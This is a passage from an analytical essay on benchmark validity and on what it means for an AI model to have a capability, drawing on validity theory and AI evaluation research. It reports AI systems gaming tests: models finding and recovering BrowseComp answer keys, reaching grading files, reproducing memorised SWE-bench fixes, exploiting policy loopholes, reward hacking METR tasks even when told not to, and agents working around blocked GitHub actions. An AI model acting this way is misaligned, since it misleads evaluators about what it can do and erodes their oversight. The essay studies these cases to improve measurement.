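The two skills overlap. *τ²-Bench* (2025) describes the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench as constraint satisfaction, where some constraints come from the policy and others from what the customer believes and wants. By that description, Opus 4.5 did much of what the tasks call for. It read the policy closely, kept track of what each ticket allowed, and ordered its actions to satisfy both the written rules and the customer. It did not show the judgement the task was meant to test, which was to refuse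 when a rule's wording permits something the rule was meant to prevent.

The objection applies to changing the fail to a pass while still calling the result a measure of policy-following, but not to keeping the fail and separately recording that the model can find loopholes in a written policy. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it doesn't recommend the airline section as a reliable measure of policy adherence.

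A tester could measure the loophole skill properly by writing new policies, only some of which contain a loophole. The model would have to find the permitted route where one existed and recognise when there wasn't one. A model that invents permissions to please an upset customer would do badly on the policies without loopholes, while a model that refuses everything would miss the loopholes in the others.

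## The case for blaming the test

Some evaluators think that when a model performs skillfully but misses the goal of a test, the result mainly reveals a fault in the task. They would set the result aside rather than count it for or against the model, then repair the task and run it again. The argument for doing this predates AI evaluation and comes from research on psychological and educational tests.

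### Two ways to measure the wrong thing

The "construct" in construct validity is the quality a test should measure, such as anxiety, reading ability or skill at fixing software. Nobody can observe it directly. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service in the United States did much to shape the modern theory of validity. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* rejected the traditional division of validity into three types and argued for a single concept covering both what a score means and how people use it.

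Messick's two main threats to validity are construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A test suffers from underrepresentation if it leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, and from irrelevant variance if scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that quality. *Unified validity and threats*, a textbook chapter, notes that these reasons include random error as well as systematic influences.

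*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example of underrepresentation. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model can do well on them and still struggle with larger numbers, so a benchmark built only from AIME problems would leave out part of mathematical skill. Irrelevant variance can arise in the 21.1% of benchmarks in the paper's review that require a structured output format, which can be difficult for models in itself. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses marks for something the benchmark wasn't meant to measure. The boat race had both problems, because its points left out most of what racing consists of and rewarded something a boat can do without racing.

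Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (an agreement score of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. But if they haven't defined the quality they want to measure, it is hard to decide whether an unexpected run shows it.

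In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend examining why models fail a benchmark. If models fail because they lack the quality it is meant to measure, their failures are evidence that the benchmark is valid. If they fail for other reasons, the review suggests that designers may need to change it. By this standard, when a model shows the skill under test and still fails, the result counts against the test.

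### Broken links between skill and score

For AI agents, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turn the idea into a chain of two equivalences:

target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing grade

The first link is task validity, which requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target capability. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate this requirement. The second is outcome validity, which requires that the grader pass all successful work and nothing else.

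A failing mark is weaker evidence that a model lacks skill when the grader rejects correct work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a skilled model produces correct work in 90% of runs and an unskilled one in 2%. If the grader is perfect, a failing mark multiplies the odds that a model is skilled by 0.10/0.98, or about 0.1, which is strong evidence against skill. If the grader instead rejects nine out of ten correct solutions, the skilled model fails 91% of the time and the unskilled one 99.8%, so a failing mark multiplies the odds by about 0.9 and provides almost no evidence.

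A pass would still multiply the odds by 45, since 0.90/0.02 and 0.09/0.002 are equal. An overly strict grader therefore makes failures less reliable as evidence but doesn't affect passes, provided that models can't pass some other way. A lax grader mostly makes passes less reliable. If testers know whether a faulty task's grader is too strict or too lax, they can sometimes keep some of the results.

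Zhu and colleagues built a checklist for agent benchmarks from their own experience, earlier reports of faults and a survey of 17 widely used benchmarks, then applied it to ten of the 17. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported their limitations or results. Follow-up experiments showed that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated how often the code was correct by about 31 percentage points because its checks varied too little. They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, without completing a single task, because it could reach the grading files.

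Faults in a test can also lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks rely on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in its browser section, and one agent's score on that section was 28 points too low.

### Passing by doing nothing

In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer asks for something that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the reservation as it is. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the reservation as it is, so it passes all of these tasks. Its score of 38% is higher than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

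*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, lists 26 results on these tasks, and half of them are below the 38% that a blank reply scores. Those include one result for GPT-5 (30%) and one for Claude Opus 4.1 (32%), though a blank reply is not better customer service than either model provides. A similar grader in the successor benchmark failed Claude Opus 4.5 for finding the customer a solution that the policy allowed. Graders of this kind can therefore pass an agent that never read the policy and fail one that read it closely.

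The low scores still have some meaning, though. A model that scores 30% must have failed some of the tasks that an idle agent passes, presumably by changing a reservation it should have left alone. That is a real weakness that an airline would want to know about. But the overall score combines it with failures on ordinary requests, and gives the idle agent full credit for restraint.

### The two SWE-bench audits

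OpenAI has twice audited a coding benchmark that it had recommended. It created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier version, SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the remaining problems were faulty and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation.

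| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, plus a second team to check flagged faults | AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, and separately five engineers per task |
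| Tasks judged faulty | 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 200 in the agent review, 249 in the engineers' review |
| Share of the full set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

In the first audit, 35.5% of the reviewed tasks had tests that required particular implementation details, which caused them to reject many working solutions. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. For one task, the original developers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

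These faults put a rough ceiling on honest scores. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, a perfect model would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The remaining gap between models would then have little to do with skill.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when developers had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text verbatim for some tasks. Passing an overly strict task would normally be good evidence of skill, but here it may only show that the model was trained on the answer.

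Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI's 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit began with tasks that a model often failed. Engineers who look only at failures will find tests that are too strict but mostly miss tests that are too easy to pass. Fixing only the overly strict tests raises scores, which benefits a company that sells models. However, OpenAI also published evidence against its own interest, showing that its model had benefited from contamination.

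The audit of SWE-bench Pro was more balanced, since it started from the full public set and also checked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged such tests to be the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The two reviews also produced different counts of broken tasks, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

Frontier models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers found faults in all but 482 of the 731 tasks. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587, so at least 105 of its passes must come from broken tasks, even if it passes every sound one. Easy tests can explain at most about 69 of those. For the rest, the model must have met demands that were stricter than the description, missing from it or at odds with it. Some models may have guessed these demands from the surrounding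 code. Others may have remembered or looked up the original fix, which Cursor's check found to be common on this benchmark.

### BrowseComp

In the SWE-bench audits, the main evidence of a faulty test was that models failed despite doing good work, or passed tasks that were flawed. The BrowseComp case is closer to the skilled runs that evaluators disagree about, because a model did something difficult to get its answer.

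BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web for hard-to-find information. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark the question came from and then looked for the answer key. It recovered the answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others.

During the test, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes these tools and a limit on the length of each run, but mentions no rule against looking for the benchmark itself. The designers evidently intended the model to find the facts, but the stated goal was to answer the question using the web. A model that finds the answer key online meets that goal without doing what the designers intended.

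Anthropic's labels reflect this ambiguity. It says an improved "cheating detection pipeline" found the cases, but calls them "unintended solutions". It also handled flagged solutions differently in two versions of the test. In the version where one copy of the model delegates work to others, the pipeline flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the pages with leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent version, Anthropic instead marked three more flagged solutions as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

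Each correction amounts to three questions out of 1,266, so neither changes the conclusion about the model's browsing skill. The re-run matters more than the size of the change because it applies the remedy this section proposes. Testers normally can't tell how many shortcut passes a model could have achieved without the shortcut, but here the estimate is eight out of 11, or 73%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%, which would have understated what the model could do.

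The same repair had a different effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Anthropic again re-ran 11 flagged questions, and only five answers were still correct. With so few questions, the difference between the two models could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a tester can't assume either that a model would have passed without the leak or that it would have failed.

The corrected score measures browsing better, but it no longer reflects that the model could identify the test it was taking and recover the answers. A company worried about how its models behave under evaluation might care more about that than about a quarter of a percentage point in the score. It is reasonable to exclude the result from the score, but someone still has to report what happened in the run.

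### How complete a specification has to be

If every unforeseen way of passing a task discredits it, almost any task could be discredited, because nobody can list every acceptable and unacceptable result in advance. Listing them is especially hard when an agent works for hours on a computer connected to the internet. By that standard, a developer could also explain away any bad result by pointing to something the instructions left out.

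Validity theory doesn't require that kind of completeness. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and adds that new findings can strengthen or weaken it over time. A tester therefore has to ask whether a fault is large enough to change the conclusion. The leaks in BrowseComp were too small to matter for the model's overall score. But a benchmark in which about 30% of the tasks are broken can't separate two models a few points apart.

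Zhu and colleagues also accept that testers sometimes can't avoid every fault, especially when they grade with automated tests or another model. They recommend that designers publish the known faults with estimates of how much each one affects scores. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for setting results aside, because if validity comes in degrees, many results from faulty tests should count for less rather than be discarded.

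### Repairs that lead to more repairs

SWE-bench has been through two rounds of selection and replacement, and OpenAI is now asking for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers. Those may also need replacing. Rogero concludes that preventing all forms of cheating is usually not feasible, and that agents often escalate when testers block one way of cheating. For example, when the Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

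Repairing a test can still work. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench and found that its grader accepted a sign of one type of attack that could appear even when the attack had not taken effect, which inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. For another type of attack, agents could meet the passing condition through an unintended route inside the test environment. Closing that route reduced their success rates by 10%.

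Some useful checks on a test take little effort. Running an agent that does nothing shows whether a task is too easy, and a working reference solution shows that the task is possible to pass. The reference solution won't reveal an overly strict test, however. In SWE-bench, the original fix passes its own tests even if they reject every other correct fix. OpenAI needed several large rounds of human review to find those faults, though it now uses AI agents for part of the work.

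Repair will catch up only if testers remove faults faster than better models find new ones, and nobody has measured these two rates together. Better models also help testers remove faults. A benchmark can be useful before it is perfect, if its remaining faults are small compared with the differences it has to detect.

Discarding results also makes the score less certain, because fewer runs remain. A bigger danger is that testers will look for faults only after a disappointing result, in which case their corrections will favour the model even if every fault they find is real. They can avoid this by auditing passes and failures alike, choosing which tasks to drop without knowing which models passed them, and dropping the same tasks for every model.

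### What a faulty test leaves unexplained

A loophole explains how a model was able to take a shortcut, but not why it did. METR tests models on the same software tasks, yet Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. A fault in tasks that every model faces can't explain that difference. Models may differ in their ability to find the loophole or their willingness to use it, and both are properties of the model.

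People who blame the test are making a claim about what the score can support. They can accept that a run that is useless as a measure of coding skill can still be good evidence of how the model behaves. They would leave the run out of the coding score and send the transcript to whoever studies that behaviour. This is a good answer if someone really does study the transcript. If the investigation stops once the test is found to be broken, the fault in the test becomes an excuse for not examining the model.

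Testers can check how much a bad specification contributed by fixing it and running the task again. When Anthropic reworded the airline policy to rule out the loopholes, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using them, so the old wording explains a good deal of what the model did. Wording explains very little in a task from a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces. Models hacked that task in 80% of runs under the original instructions, 95% when METR asked them to use only methods the designer probably intended, 80% when it asked them not to cheat, and 70% when it asked them not to reward hack.

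## What it means to say that a model has a capability

Evaluators can agree about everything that happened in a run and still disagree about the model, partly because they mean different things by "capability". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes capabilities easy to observe but ties them to the rules of one test. For example, a model that copies the answer hasn't shown the capability if the rules forbid copying, but it has if the tester forgot to forbid it.

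Other definitions require a pattern across many runs. According to *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so after minor rewording. The paper calls a capability latent if testers can bring it out by prompting or steering the model, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as consistent behaviour over groups of similar test items. It does not diagnose a missing capability from a single failed item, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer may have caused the failure.

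Under either definition, a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capability. But a model could pass consistently by copying every answer, so philosophers and psychologists have looked at what produces consistent success.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, the knowledge behind a person's use of language, and performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but slipped. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

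Firestone, a psychologist, thinks people who compare humans with machines read too much into the machines' failures. He recommends the methods psychologists use to study infants and animals. Babies who drop their favourite toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that rested on a surface or floated without support, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Other researchers thought chimpanzees might be capable of language but have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so they raised a chimpanzee among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

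These cases suggest how to keep the distinction from excusing every failure. Anyone who claims that a subject has a hidden competence is predicting that it will succeed once the obstacle is gone. The babies did succeed, but the chimpanzee did not. An evaluator who says a model could have done a task it skipped is making the same kind of prediction.

The obstacle can also be in the test. Some image-recognition programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't describe a meaningless pattern as "grey bars on a swirling background". Instead they confidently label it "crossword puzzle", which looks like a gross error. When researchers gave people a short list of labels for such patterns, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

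One of Firestone's examples seems weaker. Many image-recognition networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Researchers then trained networks on images in which texture was no help, and these networks went by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks had been able to use shape but hadn't done so until their training called for it. The experiment shows that networks of this type can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks could already use it. By the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, an ability that a model acquires only through training was absent before.

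### Failures with other causes

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, as when a student passes by cheating, or perform badly despite having it, as when a student who knows the material fails out of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt that a language model's successes show competence but rarely doubt that its failures show a lack of it.

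An "auxiliary factor" is a cause of failure that isn't part of the competence under test, such as an extra demand in the task. For example, a tester can check a model's grasp of grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering a question about grammar requires an additional skill.

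A limit on computation can have the same effect. In one experiment, a model had to fill in what was too big for some jars. After a few internal steps it chose "jars", and after more steps it chose the right answer, "glow sticks". Another possible cause is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks on a form of arithmetic and found that a network could contain a general method while memorised answers still interfered with it.

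A demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. When a model misses the goal of a test, whether an auxiliary demand is to blame depends on the test. Staying within the permitted scope isn't part of the skill of hacking a server, so a model that fails a hacking test by leaving the scope may still have the skill. But the airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed was arguably meant, in part, to test whether a model respects the purpose of the policy. If so, the failure can't be blamed on an auxiliary demand.

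Motivation can also be an auxiliary factor. Researchers test whether animals recognise themselves by putting a mark on them and a mirror in front of them. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may fail because it has no interest in removing the mark. A model that pursues a goal other than the test's seems similar, although they don't discuss that case.

People can disagree about which of a test's demands are auxiliary. Language models did well on puzzles that ask how a string of letters should change by analogy with another, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did poorly without a tool. The disagreement depends on whether counting is part of the ability to reason by analogy, which can't be determined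 from scores alone.

Models and people should be held to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses whether evaluators may dismiss a human's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks competence. If a model had to be nearly perfect to count as competent, many competent people would fail by the same standard.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying competence because a model works differently from a human. They judge competence by whether the model's method is general. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums couldn't add, because the table would be no use for a new sum, but a model with an unusual but general method could. By this standard, an unforeseen solution can be good evidence of competence, while a copied answer, like the table, is no use for new problems.

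### Abilities, tasks and intelligence

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, has argued for testing abilities rather than tasks. A task usually calls on several abilities at once, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing, and a model that passes by a shortcut may have used none of them.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to separate a task from the steps it depends on. The paper's measure of capability is:

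Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

A model's capability at a step in a task is the probability that it succeeds at that step when the tester controls how the earlier steps are done. The tester can leave those steps to the model, supply correct results for them, or supply wrong ones. Suppose a model has to read some numbers off a chart and add them up. Suppose also that it gets the right total 40% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when the tester supplies the numbers. Then it can add, and its weakness is in reading charts. The method works only if testers know which steps a task depends on, and a model that takes a shortcut may skip all of them.

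In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet separates skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. Skill is only the output of this process. A system with unlimited experience could become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still adapt poorly to a new one.

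Under Chollet's definition, a model's training matters as much as what it does in a test run. If training rewarded a model thousands of times for finding answer files, finding another shows skill but little intelligence. Finding a new kind of loophole in unfamiliar software would show more intelligence, even if the tester calls it cheating. Outsiders can seldom apply the definition to a particular run because they rarely know what the model encountered in training.

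*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, doubts that efficient learning accounts for everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. Chollet tests his idea with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that most people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this benchmark may measure an aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

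### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the account that deals most directly with missed goals in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from a view that they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions, which include the prompt and the settings. This view allows for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, but it has trouble with cases where a model does X by coincidence.

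Their example is Kevin, who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries in a test. He might have memorised every vase in it. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, and the forgeries happen to be in the worst shape. In either case he does well without being able to detect forgeries. BERT, an older language model, did something similar. It scored highly at judging whether a conclusion follows from premises, largely by checking things like how many words they shared. It did worse when researchers wrote examples in which such rules gave the wrong answer.

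Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions and over a range of suitable questions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X. They call this directedness "trying" for convenience and don't claim that the model has a will or intentions.

They also propose a test for whether a model's output is an attempt at X. It is if the output changes when the tester changes something relevant to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. If the prompt had told the model to say 57 whatever the question, changing 23 to 24 would make no difference, so the answer would not count as an attempt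 at addition.

To evaluate a model, testers would run it on many questions under several sets of conditions, discard every output that wasn't an attempt at the task, and see how reliably the model succeeded in the rest. They would have to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. A run in which the model skillfully pursued a different goal would then count as neither a pass nor a failure.

This gives a different number from either of the usual ways of scoring cheats. Say that a model passes 60 of 100 runs honestly, cheats its way to a pass in 25 and fails 15 honest attempts. Counting cheats as failures gives 60%, and counting them as passes gives 85%. Harding and Sharadin's method gives 60/75, or 80%. In general, if *s* is the share of honest passes and *c* the share of cheated ones, the result is:

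s / (1 − c)

The estimate is right for the whole set only if the model, without cheating, would have passed the tasks it cheated on at the same rate as the others. If it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, 80% is too high.

### When the model is pursuing another end

The test for trying works well for a model that ignores the question, but less well for one that tries to give the right answer by copying it. Suppose the answers to a set of sums are in a file that the model can read. If the tester changes 23 to 24 in one of the sums and updates the file, the copied answer changes from 57 to 58, and if the tester only rewords the question, the copied answer stays the same. The model therefore passes both parts of the test without doing any addition.

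Harding and Sharadin reply that testers must look for changes that would affect one activity but not the other. For example, putting a wrong answer in the file would show whether the model was copying or adding. But testers have to think of copying before they can check for it, and in a long run on a computer, the model may have many possible routes to an answer.

They also consider only changes that the model could meet in actual use. If the file were always there and always right, copying would give the model an ability specific to that setting. They say the same of Kevin, who could work for an auctioneer who handled only vases that Kevin had memorised. This seems right for the auctioneer, but a tester usually wants to know what the model could do elsewhere.

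The result also depends heavily on how testers describe X. A model that copies an answer is trying to return the correct answer but not to work it out, so the same run counts as a successful attempt under the first description and as no attempt under the second. Harding and Sharadin require testers to fix what counts as success before deciding whether the model has the ability, so their account can't be used to choose between these descriptions, and the choice depends instead on what the test is for.

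Long runs are also harder to score because a model can start by trying a task and then switch to cheating. Suppose a model honestly attempts 100 tasks and solves 50, but gives up and cheats on 30 of the other 50. A tester who looks only at the final output would discard those 30 and report 50/70, or about 71%, although the model tried all 100 tasks and solved half. The tester would have to split each of those 30 runs where the cheating starts and count the abandoned attempt as a failure. Harding and Sharadin designed their test for models that answer in text, and they leave open what test would suit larger systems or models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

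Finally, a model may never try. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It seems to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would produce hate speech if it tried. As a possible fix, they require that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to the result. How available an action is depends on how likely the model is to take it. If a model took a shortcut in every run, their protocol would discard every run and leave no evidence of whether the model has the capability.

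### The agent that ran past the coin

Language models are hard to study in this respect because nobody knows exactly what they were trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a case they could control. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a route, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

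For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles. The agent had kept its skill at crossing levels but was pursuing something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

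A score alone would have hidden this. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels and compared it with a baseline that took no notice of the coin. The baseline still got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.63 points better. The difference may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who saw a success rate of about 59% might have thought the agent was fairly good at collecting coins. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their figures aren't comparable.)

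It is less clear what the agent was pursuing. It might have been heading right or heading for the wall, which had always coincided in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates how promising a position is gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same system pointed to different goals, so even in a small game agent, it is hard to determine what the agent was trying to do by examining it.

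Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal way to recognise purposeful behaviour without assuming that the goal is the intended one. They compare how probable a path would be if an agent pursuing some goal had produced it with how probable it would be under a simple mechanical rule. In a small grid world, this method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a program that reliably went to the wrong square, and 0.0674 to one that got stuck when they moved its starting point. Harding and Sharadin's account needs a test of whether a run was an attempt at anything, and this method could provide one. However, Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

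The experiment supports counting skill separately from the goal, but only the skill that the agent showed, which was crossing levels. Collecting a coin in the middle of a level also requires noticing it and steering towards it, and the agent gave no clear sign that it could do either. When the researchers trained agents with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels, the agents did much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) likewise found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could collect them anywhere. Both results came from newly trained agents, so they show that the skill is easy to learn but don't show that the original agent had it.

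The CoinRun result also differs from most cheating on tests. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified reward earns a high score in an unintended way, as the boat in the lagoon did. Their agent had a correct reward and scored poorly on it. The experiment shows that an agent can act skillfully while pursuing the wrong goal, but it isn't evidence about why language models take shortcuts.

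### Spurious and real failures

METR (2024) applies a similar distinction in its example guidelines on elicitation, which are instructions for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement. Testers first use a set of practice tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training. They then run the real test and sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

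METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on nearly all tasks. Software bugs are always spurious, and so are refusals on ethical grounds, because a little extra training would probably remove them. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model gets a difficult technical concept wrong. METR has a separate category, tradeoffs, for habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of its allowance.

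| Type of failure | What testers do during the real test |
|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Leave it as a failure, after a serious effort to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | Either treat it as spurious, or fix the main problems on the practice tasks and leave the rest |

In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder says this makes an evaluation more like a protocol than a data set. Two testers using the same tasks could report different capabilities if they sorted the failures differently.

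A run that misses the goal can count as either a spurious failure or a real one. METR lists abandoning the task to pursue some other particular goal as spurious, and getting distracted from the goal or forgetting it as real. The reasoning seems to be that a consistent wrong habit can be corrected, while a model that loses track of a long task lacks a capability. The signs METR suggests for a spurious failure include that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and that it recurs, mostly in the same direction.

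METR's guidelines weren't written with today's cheating in mind. Their examples of a model pursuing another goal are mild, such as writing instructions for a human instead of doing the task. They also list aiming at something very different from the highest expected score as a spurious failure, but a model that cheats is often aiming at that score. If a tester did classify cheating as a spurious failure, rerunning the task without the shortcut would fit METR's later practice, but counting the cheated run as a success would not, because METR now scores cheated passes as failures.

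The categories are also tentative. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected. METR's guide to autonomy evaluations adds that its method may overestimate a model's capabilities if testers wrongly treat failures as spurious. That risk is greatest when the model performs skillfully, because testers who see an impressive transcript may be tempted to assume that the model could easily have done what it was asked.

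### Two invented runs

Suppose a model is asked to find the shortest route for a van that has to visit 12 shops. In one run, it finds a file with the expected route and submits that. In another, it finds the shops' opening hours in the data and submits the shortest route that respects them, although the task didn't ask for this. The grader marks this second route wrong because a shorter one exists. But the model has solved a harder problem, and if its method is general, it would also find the shortest route for shops that never close.

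| Account | The model submits a stolen route | The model solves the harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under a stated protocol (*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*) | Shown, unless the rules forbid using the file | Not shown, because the answer is wrong under the rules |
| Competence and performance (Chomsky, Firestone) | A correct answer, but no evidence of the knowledge behind route planning | A wrong answer that may hide competence; removing the opening hours would test this |
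| Auxiliary factors (Millière and Rathkopf) | Success without competence, like the cheating student's | Probably competent at route planning, if sticking to the question isn't part of that ability |
| Conditional account (Harding and Sharadin) | No attempt at planning a route, so testers discard it; a successful attempt at finding the answer | No attempt at the set task if the route changes with the opening hours; one successful attempt at the harder task |
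| Abilities rather than tasks (Hernández-Orallo) | Tells us about searching files, not planning | Strong evidence of planning, weaker evidence of following instructions |
| Skill and intelligence (Chollet) | Shows little intelligence if training had taught the model to look for such files | Shows more if the model had little experience of similar problems |
| Spurious and real failures (METR) | Outside the scheme, which sorts failures, until the tester marks the pass as a failure | Spurious if the model habitually adds constraints and a short instruction stops it; real if it lost track of the task |

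## Whether the model understood the task and could have done it as intended

A model that copies the answer to a task may have been unable to work it out. It may also have been able to, but copied because that was quicker or because it interpreted the task as allowing it. The transcripts can look identical in these cases, so they may not show whether the model could have solved the task itself.

Evaluators have four ways to investigate. They can ask the model about what it did, change the instructions, close the shortcut, or set a task that has no honest solution. If an honest solution exists, the possible explanations lead to different predictions:

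| Why the model took the shortcut | If testers ask about it | If testers forbid it | If testers close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding: it took the shortcut for an acceptable way to do the task | Calls it acceptable | Stops, and may succeed honestly | May succeed honestly |
| Inability: it couldn't do the intended work | Could answer either way | May stop, but then fails | Fails |
| Choice: it could tell what the task required and could do it, but took the shortcut anyway | Admits that the user didn't want it, if it answers truthfully | May carry on | Succeeds honestly |

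"Choice", like Harding and Sharadin's "trying", is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has a will. The explanations can overlap, since a model may identify a shortcut as unwanted and still be unable to do the task without it.

### Asking the model

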